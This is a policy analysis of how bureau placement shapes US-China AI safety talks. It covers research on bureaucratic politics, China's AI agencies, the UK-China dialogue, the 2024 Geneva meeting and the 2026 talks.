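The example favours the second bureau, but changing a few details would reverse that. The intelligence agency might have thought the hotline officer naive and blocked his proposal for a year. The officer who used to track smuggled chips might have known that Torrin already had most of the forty tasks, and she might have been the only person who could convince the agency that sharing them would give away almost nothing.

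### The case for a threat-minded bureau

A good reason to let officials from a threats bureau run the talks is that they are more likely to have permission to read secret material on AI systems and their safeguards. They are also more likely to know the people who wrote it and to be able to judge how much of it the rival already knows. Officials in a bureau devoted to dialogue may have to ask another office whether a sentence is safe to say, and refusing is always the more cautious answer for that office to give.

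A formal model gives some support to sending a negotiator who knows what the ministry's side would lose by agreeing. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) analysed a negotiation in which one party does not know how much it would lose by agreeing, but can send a biased agent who does. Sending the agent can leave that party better off under some conditions, but may also cause wasteful delay. A foreign minister who cannot tell what a test method would reveal is in a similar position. The model doesn't favour hawks in particular, since it also covers an agent who is keener to agree than the party she represents.

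A threat-minded bureau may also be better able to win domestic support for an agreement. If officials known for their suspicion of China recommend a deal, sceptical legislators will find it harder to call it naive. Leaders seem to want this kind of protection. Malis, in *Peer-Reviewed Publications*, an online list of papers, reported that across many countries, leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as those from hawkish parties to appoint defence and foreign ministers from another party or from none. This fits a model in which leaders trade off good advice, domestic approval and the ability to deter rivals, but the evidence is descriptive and other explanations are possible.

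A bureau devoted to dialogue may have little influence within its own government. If its officials warn against every measure that might upset the rival, their colleagues will learn to discount the warnings. Even presidents who want better relations may bypass their diplomats. When Jimmy Carter was considering normal relations with China, he was "leery of channeling my proposals through the State Department" because he did not feel he had its full support. Making the bureau legally independent, as the United States did with its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1961 to 1999, would not require a president to listen to it either.

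An official's formal standing can matter as much as the bureau's outlook. In a separate paper on ambassadors, Malis found that acting officials argued less over policy in their cables and got less access to top decision-makers than those appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They were also less successful at getting their host countries' concerns onto the American agenda. Center was the acting envoy when he led the State Department's delegation in Geneva. If the same pattern holds in Washington, a confirmed head of a threats bureau could do more for the talks than an acting head of a friendlier one.

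This case gives good reason to think the bureau could get a deal approved, but less reason to think it would seek one. Officials can use their credibility with sceptics to defend an agreement or to block it, and a mandate to counter adversaries gives them more reason to block it. Their expertise may also be in the wrong subject. Someone who has spent ten years studying Chinese cyberattacks knows a lot about misuse, but not necessarily about why an AI system might accidentally escape its developer's control.

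### Does an official's office decide her position?

*Bureaucratic Politics* (Allison and Halperin, 1972), the usual starting point for the idea that offices shape policy, treats a government's actions abroad as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests, rather than as a single actor's plan. Graham Allison had already popularised Miles' Law, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Penn State's *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, a set of course notes on Allison's theories, adds that most organisations define their health as growth in budget, staff and territory. If so, the head of a bureau for countering adversaries has a reason to be uneasy about good relations with them, because a calmer rivalry would make the bureau's budget harder to defend.

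The notes also list what a leader must change over time to redirect an organisation: its personnel, rewards, information and budgets. Few leaders stay long enough to change all four. A Secretary who added "reduce the risk of AI accidents" to a bureau's mandate but left its staff and promotion criteria alone would probably change the bureau very little. However, Allison and Halperin offered a framework for explaining policy and did not measure how often an official's office predicts her position.

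Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, identified 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when American leaders considered using force. He collected 5,404 statements that 176 officials made to the president about them, in speech or in writing. He classified a sample by hand, by whether the statements concerned the adversary's politics, such as its leaders' resolve and public support, or its military forces. He then trained a program to classify the rest. It was 88% accurate in tests. To measure uncertainty, he counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

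State Department officials were about 60% more likely than officials elsewhere to emphasise the adversary's politics. They also used more words that express uncertainty, which made up 5.6% of what they said, compared with 5.0% for other agencies. This is partly because it is harder to learn whether a foreign leader will back down than to find missiles with satellites and aircraft.

Schub then compared the policies that civilian officials from the State and Defense departments recommended. Defense officials were more aggressive in 18 crises and State officials in 15, and the two groups did not really differ in the other 28. The same two officials could also swap sides. In 1969, Secretary of Defense Laird approved of bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State Rogers opposed it. Three years later, Laird opposed sending B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers accepted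 it.

In Schub's data, an official's office affected what she told the president, which makes it plausible that a threats bureau would write a different brief from a dialogue bureau. But her office did not predict how hawkish her advice would be, so a threats bureau would not necessarily recommend hostility. The finding on uncertainty might matter after an AI accident, when someone may have to tell the president that nobody yet knows whether it was an attack. The data suggest that a diplomat would be more likely to say so.

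This is hard to apply to placement for two reasons. Schub compared whole departments, whereas two bureaus of the same ministry share a Secretary, a career system and often staff. He also studied crises in which the president was paying attention and could punish advisers who slanted their reports. He warned that Miles' Law might hold better in quieter times and further down the hierarchy. Officials at those lower levels clear most proposals on AI testing. Schub looked at lower-level messages in one crisis, Cambodia's seizure of the American ship Mayaguez in 1975, and found the same differences in subject and uncertainty, but he did not test whether officials at that level were more hawkish.

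### Whether offices can check each other

A badly chosen bureau does less harm if other offices can correct it. This is roughly the lesson of Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War*, which Mastro (2025) reviews in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. Jost studied the rules for how information moves between a leader and the diplomatic, defence and intelligence bureaucracies. In what he calls integrated institutions, officials can reach the leader and can see and challenge each other's reports. In siloed institutions, they can reach the leader but cannot check each other. In fragmented institutions, the leader keeps officials at a distance.

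The book classifies the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Countries with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their main aims. In one comparison, the book looks at Mao Zedong in 1962 and 1969. In 1962 he still had integrated institutions and bargained fairly accurately with the United States. By 1969 he had fragmented them, and he expected an ambush of Soviet troops on the border to make Moscow ease tensions. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) applied the theory to Beijing.

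Jost measured success in crises, which is quite different from whether a meeting on AI testing takes place. His theory also doesn't predict which bureau should lead, but it implies that the choice matters less when the China desk, the intelligence agencies and the scientists can all read the lead bureau's reports and complain to the leader. A dialogue bureau that nobody checks could mislead a president about Beijing's intentions as badly as a threats bureau could.

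Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, studied messages going the other way, from a government to its rival. They compared India's diplomatic signalling before and after it reformed its institutions in the mid-1960s, using sources from six countries on its negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. They argued that a government's institutions can garble a message before the rival receives it. The evidence covers only two negotiations by one country, but the problem is similar in AI talks. A warning about an escaped AI agent is useful only if Beijing receives the same message from every American office that sends one.

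### What happens when the diplomat is missing

None of this shows that the choice of official changes how two governments treat each other. Malis tested that directly, using the fact that American ambassadors usually leave after about three years. While a post is empty, or the new ambassador is still learning the job, the official who cares most about relations with that country has less influence in Washington. If diplomats matter, relations should be worse in those years.

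A president may withdraw an ambassador when a quarrel is already coming, so comparing years with and without a change of ambassador would be misleading. Malis instead looked at whether a new ambassador had arrived three years earlier. Such an arrival made a change of ambassador about 25 percentage points more likely, and Washington could hardly have timed that arrival to suit a quarrel that had not yet begun. Researchers call this a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign the treatment in a way that has little to do with the outcome.

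The data covered countries that had normal diplomatic relations with the United States between 1960 and 2014. A change of ambassador raised the chance of a new militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force short of war, by 2.2 percentage points in that year. Such disputes began in only about 1% of the years without a change. American exports to the country fell by about 10%. Both effects appeared in the third year after an ambassador's arrival and not in the second or fourth, as one would expect if the departures caused them.

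In 1994 Ambassador James Blanchard calmed one of the disputes, a quarrel with Canada over salmon, by persuading the White House to limit the American catch. He left in 1996, and the post stayed empty into the next year. In May 1997 Canada, frustrated with the stalled negotiations, ordered its coast guard to seize American fishing boats. Malis thought the Canadians no longer had an influential American official they trusted to handle their complaints.

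Gertz (2017) had used a similar method and found that American investors were significantly more likely to take foreign governments to arbitration while the post of ambassador was vacant.

Malis and Gertz each compared an established ambassador with an absent or newly arrived one, while the rest of the embassy kept working. Neither compared one bureau with another, so their findings don't show that AI talks will go badly without a diplomat in charge. The nearest equivalent in AI talks would be a reorganisation that left nobody with both an interest in good relations with China and the standing to defend it. Moving the talks to a threats bureau might have that effect, but it might not if the China desk still cleared every draft and the Secretary listened to it.

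Leaders' attention probably matters too. Malis and Thrall (2025) studied more than 5,000 bilateral American agreements from 1989 to 2016 and found that better-staffed embassies pursued more cooperation when presidents were seeking re-election and had less time for foreign policy. Officers' specialities also influenced which subjects they pursued. One standard deviation more officers at an embassy was associated with a rise of about 18 percentage points in the rate of signing agreements, where a typical country signed about 0.52 every six months. If bureaus in Washington behave like embassies, placement should matter less while two presidents are personally promoting an AI dialogue, and more once they have lost interest and left it to their staff.

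### Why placement may be a symptom

The main obstacle to proving that placement matters is still reverse causation. Leaders tend to pick an office that suits the state of relations, so relations may determine placement even when placement seems to determine relations.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the pattern could be. Suppose rivals begin 50 sets of talks when relations are fairly good and 50 when they are bad, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second survive a serious quarrel, whichever bureau is in charge. Leaders assign 40 of the talks begun in good times to a dialogue bureau and 10 to a threats bureau, and do the reverse in bad times. Each bureau then runs 50 sets of talks, of which 34 survive under the dialogue bureau and 16 under the threats bureau. Someone who compared only those totals would conclude that dialogue bureaus were more than twice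 as good.

Research gives good reason to expect this problem. Stephen Krasner, an early critic of Allison, wrote (in a passage Schub quotes) that the most important channel in government is the president's ear, and that the president has "a major role in determining who whispers in it". *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that leaders depend on advisers but also design the process that controls the advisers' influence. *Bureaucracies at War* finds that nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their national security institutions enough to move them from one of Jost's types to another. Leaders tended to shut bureaucrats out when they feared them politically.

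The bias can also run the other way. A leader might give the hardest talks to the most capable office, whose record would then look poor. Malis found signs of a similar pattern with ambassadors. The simple comparison of years put the extra risk of a dispute when a post was empty at about one percentage point, less than half of what the natural experiment showed. One explanation is that Washington avoids leaving posts empty where a gap would do the most damage. A researcher who found no difference between two bureaus therefore could not assume that placement was irrelevant, because the more capable bureau may have been given harder talks.

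### Comparisons that could separate the two

The best evidence would come from talks that moved to a different office for reasons unrelated to the rival. A new law might merge two bureaus to save money, or a retiring Under Secretary's successor might divide the work differently. A researcher could follow talks with the same country before and after the move, alongside talks on other subjects that stayed where they were. If missed meetings or unrelated disputes became a problem only in the talks that moved, placement would look like a cause. It would look more like a symptom if all the talks deteriorated together or the trouble began before the move.

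The State Department's 2025 reorganisation is an imperfect test of how a bureau's mandate affects talks. It moved many offices at once and affected relations with countries its planners did not have in mind. But a new administration had just brought in new policies, and the department designed the Bureau of Emerging Threats explicitly with China and other adversaries in mind. Talks with smaller countries would be a cleaner test than talks with Beijing, although they would reveal less about rivalry.

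Studying staff rotation might work better, because American career diplomats change posts regularly. A researcher could copy Malis's method and study what happens when the officer who runs a dialogue leaves on schedule and someone with a different background takes over. This would test the effect of the people a bureau hires, but not of its mandate. It would also need many dialogues on subjects such as cyber security and climate, because governments have held far too few AI meetings with each other to compare.

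Clearance records would provide the most direct test of the argument. A historian who had a proposal's first draft, every office's changes and the final text could see who removed what, and whether the lead bureau resisted. If similar proposals from two bureaus looked the same after clearance, the mandate would matter much less than its critics and defenders suppose. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, praised recent research for its detailed data on individual officials, but noted that some groups of bureaucrats remain understudied. Secrecy is one likely reason. Schub (2022) had to stop at the Carter administration because the government had not released enough later documents. Historians could wait just as long for the drafts that American officials took to Geneva in 2024.

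## Who handles AI talks on the Chinese side

Between May 2024 and September 2026, China put three sets of officials in charge of AI talks with other governments. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led its delegation to Geneva in 2024. The ministry's Department of Arms Control led talks with Britain a year later. In September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiators discussed AI with American officials in New York. The planning, science, industry and internet agencies arguably had a stronger claim to the subject, because they write the rules for Chinese AI companies and plan the computing centres those companies need.

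China has two hierarchies, the government and the Communist Party. Government ministries and agencies issue almost all of the country's AI regulations. Party commissions, chaired by Xi or another senior leader, rank above them, set the direction and hold most of the power. An existing agency sometimes doubles as the office that does a commission's daily work. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A CAC official may therefore have more direct access to the top leaders than her title suggests.

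### What each body controls

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* sorts these bodies by what American officials could usefully discuss with each. He warned that turf wars in Beijing are hard to follow from outside and that parts of his account were informed speculation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* covers much of the same material, with more on the security agencies.

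| Body | What it controls | What it could offer in AI safety talks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Daily relations with the United States | Knowledge of the other disputes under way |
| Foreign Ministry, Department of Arms Control | Arms control, and coordination of AI work across the ministry | Experience of security talks |
| Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The Party's direction of foreign policy | Access to top leaders |
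| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, computing infrastructure and coordination of AI policy between ministries | A view of AI policy as a whole |
| CAC | Binding AI regulations, and the registration and testing of models | Knowledge of testing and standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research strategy and funding for major projects | Advice on where the technology is heading |
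| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work behind regulation | Industry standards |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and other trade tools | Bargaining power over technology trade |
| Ministry of Finance | Little in AI policy | Contacts with the US Treasury |
| Public security and state security ministries | Policing of networks, and intelligence | Knowledge of cyberattacks |

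Sheehan found that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power in their own system, while the powerful ones often have little experience with foreigners or little wish to meet them. Party bodies have traditionally left most diplomacy to the state, but the Central Foreign Affairs Commission took part in the Geneva talks. Sheehan hoped other Party commissions would do the same, since they have the power to make decisions.

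### What changes with the lead

A regional department led the Chinese side in 2024, which suggests that China treated the dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The department published the Chinese readout on its own social media account, Geopolitechs noted at the time.

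Officials who want to improve relations with the United States have good reason to raise other disputes that are damaging them, which in 2024 included American controls on chip exports. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that China had sent foreign policy experts who wanted those controls lifted, while the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. That description fits the leadership of China's delegation better than the whole group, which also included officials from the planning, science, industry and internet agencies.

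The Department of Arms Control would be more likely to treat AI as a security problem. Its head is the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, and Sheehan thought it would be a better lead than the regional department. Some Chinese proposals would suit it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested extending the US-China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by aisafetychina, collects this and other proposals that Chinese scholars made around the May 2026 summit.

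Another scholar in that collection, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, wanted the two governments to exchange methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but did not want AI security to become an excuse for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchanges as security matters. Arms controllers might struggle to keep to that limit, since they usually deal with weapons. Asia Society thought the arms control framework might prove unworkable for talks on testing and releasing commercial models because so much money is at stake.

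An arms control lead would also have trouble making promises for the rest of the government. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks, but Asia Society judged that it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. The ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including an institute at Tsinghua. If American negotiators asked whether Chinese companies would test their models for a particular danger, a Foreign Ministry official could explain China's position but would need the CAC or another agency to require the tests.

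The NDRC is in a stronger position. ChatGPT's release exposed a gap with the United States that alarmed Chinese leaders, and they apparently asked the commission to coordinate AI policy between ministries, though they never made this role public. Sheehan had heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group to do this, but could not confirm it. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second-leading signatory of important AI regulations, which is better evidence of its role. It also runs the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

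With the NDRC leading, the talks would probably cover economic development as well as safety. That could give Chinese officials more to gain from attending, but it would also make the discussion more likely to turn to computing power and chips. Asia Society had a lower opinion of the NDRC's qualifications than Sheehan did, because the commission is not mainly a technical agency and focuses on data centres and industrial policy rather than the dangers of advanced models.

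American testers would have most in common with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), although the two sides might mean different things by a safety test. For most of the past five years, the CAC tested models mainly for political risk, the chance that a chatbot would produce material that violated China's controls on online content. It built a system of compulsory registration and pre-release testing for that purpose. It has since turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

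In September 2025, two bodies that work under the CAC's guidance published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and introduces a way to grade risks. One of the two bodies, the standards committee TC260, is now turning the framework into technical standards. American officials could compare those standards with their own tests without first agreeing on a definition of AI safety.

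But the CAC has little experience discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which could make some American officials uneasy about dealing with him. Sheehan thought the CAC could lead a working group on testing but was unlikely to lead the whole delegation.

The science ministry has more diplomatic experience. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister and former AI scientist, to the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023. For the Paris summit in 2025, however, China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees the industry ministry. Sheehan suggested that this reflected a change in the summit's emphasis and China's greater interest in it. He also gave an explanation that does not depend on a change in policy. Chinese leaders believed their invitation to Britain had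 come at the last minute, whereas the one to Paris came early and was addressed to China's leader.

If the Commerce Ministry led the talks, AI safety would be most closely linked to the dispute over technology exports. Unlike the Foreign Ministry, the Commerce Ministry has export controls to bargain with. But its negotiators might still need approval from home for an offer, because higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security.

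### The talks with Britain

China's talks with Britain provide a rough check on how much the lead office determines the agenda, because the same Chinese official led two quite different meetings. On 20 September 2024, Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the Department of Arms Control, met Stephen Lillie, the British Foreign Office's director for defence and international security, in London. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2024) lists AI among the subjects of the meeting, along with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, outer space, conventional weapons and the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China.

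Eight months later, on 20 May 2025, Sun Xiaobo co-chaired a meeting in Beijing that was only about AI. His counterpart this time was Chris Jones, who ran the British Foreign Office's technology work. According to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, officials from Britain's science and technology department and its Cabinet Office also took part. The two governments agreed to pursue practical cooperation on the "healthy and safe development" of AI, according to *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

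The Chinese lead was the same at both meetings, but the British counterpart and the purpose had changed, and AI went from one item on a list of weapons to the whole agenda. An arms control department can evidently discuss technology policy if the other government sends technology officials and both sides agree on the subject in advance. If Sun Xiaobo's department represented China in talks with the United States, Washington would not have to assume that Beijing wanted a weapons treaty.

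The NDRC, the CAC and the science and industry ministries all attended the 2025 talks with Britain, and the same four had gone to Geneva the year before. Beijing seems to have a fairly settled idea of which domestic agencies belong in an AI dialogue, and to change mainly which office leads the delegation. A lack of officials from technical agencies on the Chinese side is unlikely to explain any difference between the two sets of talks, although the lists don't show whether an agency sent an engineer or someone from its international office.

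The British visitors also visited the World Internet Conference organisation the same day, and their hosts there invited closer cooperation on AI, according to China Daily (2025). The CAC hosts its annual gathering in Wuzhen, so the visit may have given Jones another way to reach people close to the regulator without asking the CAC to take the lead.

The dialogue met again in Beijing on 20 May 2026 with the same two co-chairs, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Two meetings exactly a year apart suggest that the dialogue has its own calendar, one of the four tests of a separate channel. The United States and China held no formal talks on AI risks in that period.

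The Department of Arms Control does not deserve all the credit for this. Britain, like Australia, is not competing with China over advanced models, so the talks would probably have been easier whichever department led them. They are evidence that an arms control department can lead a regular AI dialogue, but weaker evidence that it would have kept one going with Washington.

### Sheehan's delegation and the limits of capacity

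After the May 2026 summit, Sheehan proposed dividing the Chinese delegation's work among several agencies. He considered Vice-Premier He Lifeng the logical counterpart to Bessent and the NDRC the logical agency to lead the delegation. He Lifeng was a vice-chair and then chair of the NDRC between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. The CAC could take charge of testing, while the science ministry would discuss the technology's long-term course and the industry ministry its practical uses. If Beijing did not want the NDRC to lead, Sheehan expected it to turn to the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control. He added that Washington could not simply choose its counterparts, because Beijing would have its own views on whom it wanted to meet.

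The plan gives the talks a senior politician, a coordinating agency and people who know how China tests models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. But He Lifeng also negotiates tariffs, so a trade quarrel could leave the technical officials without a leader, like Halvia's engineers.

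Asia Society was more worried about what would happen after a successful meeting. It argued that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models, national security authority, an understanding of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to the top leaders. Mistrust still matters in this account, but officials could fail to carry out an agreement even if both presidents wanted it.

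If an American official called the Chinese Foreign Ministry to warn that an AI agent on a server in Hangzhou was breaking into hospitals in Ohio, the diplomat who answered could not turn the agent off. She might first call CNCERT, a cyber emergency body under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), to find out which company operated the server. She might then need the Ministry of Public Security, which polices companies' network security, to make that company act. If the agent belonged to the army, both bodies might be unaware of it. She would also have to ask someone senior what she could tell the Americans, who might have been waiting for an hour by then.

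Putting a more senior official in charge would help only up to a point, because the four domestic agencies that attended both sets of talks come under three different members of the leadership. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang is responsible for the NDRC and the science ministry, Zhang Guoqing for the industry ministry, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, for the CAC. He Lifeng has influence at the NDRC through his former colleagues but formally controls none of the four. Only Xi has authority over all of them, and he is unlikely to spend much time on technical details such as server logs.

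China's attempt to create an AI safety institute shows how competition within the bureaucracy can affect technical talks. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. They eventually created the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. Sheehan was told that it comes under the NDRC.

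The association does not test models, although several of its members do. Its nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government body that evaluates models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. If Washington sent testers from the centre, Beijing would have to decide which member should meet them. One candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make a meeting awkward.

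Technical officials would face political problems too. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety properly, but officials in Washington can hear this as a request for American technology. American companies also work closely with their government, which can make Beijing suspect that the companies are part of the American security state.

Asia Society expected several small channels rather than a treaty, and thought the first results would take at least one to two years. Technical bodies might compare tests while diplomats and security officials supervised, starting with risks both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

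Asia Society's argument is persuasive about carrying out agreements but weaker about why talks end. It says the Geneva channel didn't survive the change of American president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it. But new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects, and Singer thought the Americans had brought technical experts to Geneva. The two presidents also agreed in September 2026 to create an incident channel, before either government had built the kind of institution Asia Society had in mind. Reaching that agreement didn't require much capacity, though answering a midnight call about an incident would.

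### How Beijing chose its lead in 2026

The first sign of whom Beijing might choose pointed to the Finance Ministry, one of the less obvious candidates. Before the May summit, Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had taken part in discussions about setting up a channel. Bessent was leading for the Americans, and Washington was waiting for Beijing to name his counterpart. This account came from anonymous officials or others familiar with the discussions. Sheehan thought Liao's early role might mean that the Finance Ministry would keep a coordinating job, mostly because it is the US Treasury's natural counterpart.

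On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. His statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), did not name a lead office. The ministry's Department of Arms Control, which met the British the next day, was one possible choice.

In July, Beijing had apparently not yet decided which officials from which ministries to send to the talks. A source told Reuters that Chinese authorities would deliberate for another month before choosing, according to The Standard's *US China to hold AI talks in September sources say*. The same source said China wanted technical rather than political discussions, which would seem to favour the CAC or the science ministry.

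The subjects Beijing wanted to raise may help explain the delay. Analysts told Reuters that its priorities included Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and how the United States would control the release of future models. Beijing also wanted to know whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No single agency could speak with authority on all three subjects, because Mythos is a natural subject for security agencies and the CAC, while restrictions on open-weight models also concern the industry and commerce ministries.

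By 4 September, reports were naming possible Chinese participants. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, cited a source who said that He Lifeng could lead because protocol made him Bessent's counterpart, but that Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang instead. Science minister Yin Hejun might also attend. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Choosing him would have put the leader with the strongest formal claim to AI policy in charge of the talks and further separated them from the tariff negotiations.

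The sources said the participants could still change, and American officials disagreed about the date. According to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a White House official said no AI meeting was planned for mid-September. A Treasury spokesperson told Reuters that the two sides might meet in October.

There is less evidence that Cai Qi might take charge. Asia Society wrote that he "could become a key player" in the dialogue because he is close to Xi and chairs the commission above the CAC, which lets him see its assessments of AI threats early. He also holds a position in the Party's Central National Security Commission. These are good reasons to expect Cai to influence China's position, but they don't show that Beijing planned to send him, and Chen's source did not name him as a possible lead.

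On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen's source was right about He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York, but the talks Chen had described as devoted exclusively to AI turned out to be part of a trade round. The Business Times reported that Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, also attended.

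Neither the Commerce Ministry's statement nor the earlier reports explain why Beijing chose He Lifeng. The order of events suggests that the American choice shaped the Chinese one. Washington had put Bessent in charge by May, and He Lifeng was already his counterpart on trade. A Chinese department ran AI talks with Britain, and a more senior leader coordinated AI policy, but neither was Bessent's usual counterpart.

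## The Geneva talks of May 2024

On 14 May 2024, roughly nine officials each from the United States and China met in Geneva for seven hours to discuss the dangers of AI, The Japan Times (2024) reported. They reached no agreement, and the two governments held no more official talks on the subject until 2026. Several American analysts blame the choice of delegates, saying that Washington sent technology specialists while Beijing sent diplomats who wanted to talk about chips. If they are right, the meeting is strong evidence that placement affects AI safety talks.

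### What each side planned

Presidents Biden and Xi called for the talks at Woodside in November 2023, when they affirmed the need to bring together government experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House readout of the Geneva meeting. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* described this as one of three deals from the summit, along with restoring military contacts and cooperating against fentanyl. The countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December and defence officials met at the Pentagon in January, whereas the AI talks took six months to arrange. The defence officials were resuming an annual meeting, but the two governments had never held an AI dialogue with each other.

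US officials described the talks narrowly. On a press call the Friday before, a senior official said they were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The official expected an exchange of views on technical risks but no particular deliverables. An official quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* ruled out technical collaboration and joint research, and added that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies include controls on chip exports.

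But the same official said that China was rapidly adopting AI in its civilian, military and security sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would let Washington raise this complaint directly. The American plan therefore included this political subject while excluding another.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a somewhat different agenda, covering AI's technological risks and global governance, according to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. Global governance is mostly about who writes the international rules for AI. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the main role, which would give Washington less control over the rules.

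### The delegations and the readouts

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council staff, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting technology envoy. Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese one. The two readouts agree on which institutions sent people:

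- United States: the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department
- China: the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

They agree on much less about the conversation. The table compares the American readout with the Chinese one, which Geopolitechs published in both languages.

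| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Main topic | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI's technological risks, global governance and other issues |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development, for rich and poor countries | Economic and social development; AI should be "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
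| International rules | Build a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role and agree on a framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council spokesperson who issued the American readout, didn't explain what misuse she meant. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that American officials had to mention these for voters in an election year. The official's remarks before the meeting suggest that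 it also included military uses.

The English translation of China's readout says the two sides discussed "other issues of mutual concern", but the Chinese text is closer to "other issues of concern to each side", which could include a subject that only one side wanted to discuss, such as chips. The Chinese text also calls the Geneva talks the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies that Beijing expected more meetings, though neither country's readout gives a date for the next one.

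Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered a calm discussion a success in itself when relations were so tense. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, similarly described mid-level officials who had set low expectations and met them by holding the talks.

### The mismatch explanation

Some of the Americans involved were more disappointed. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

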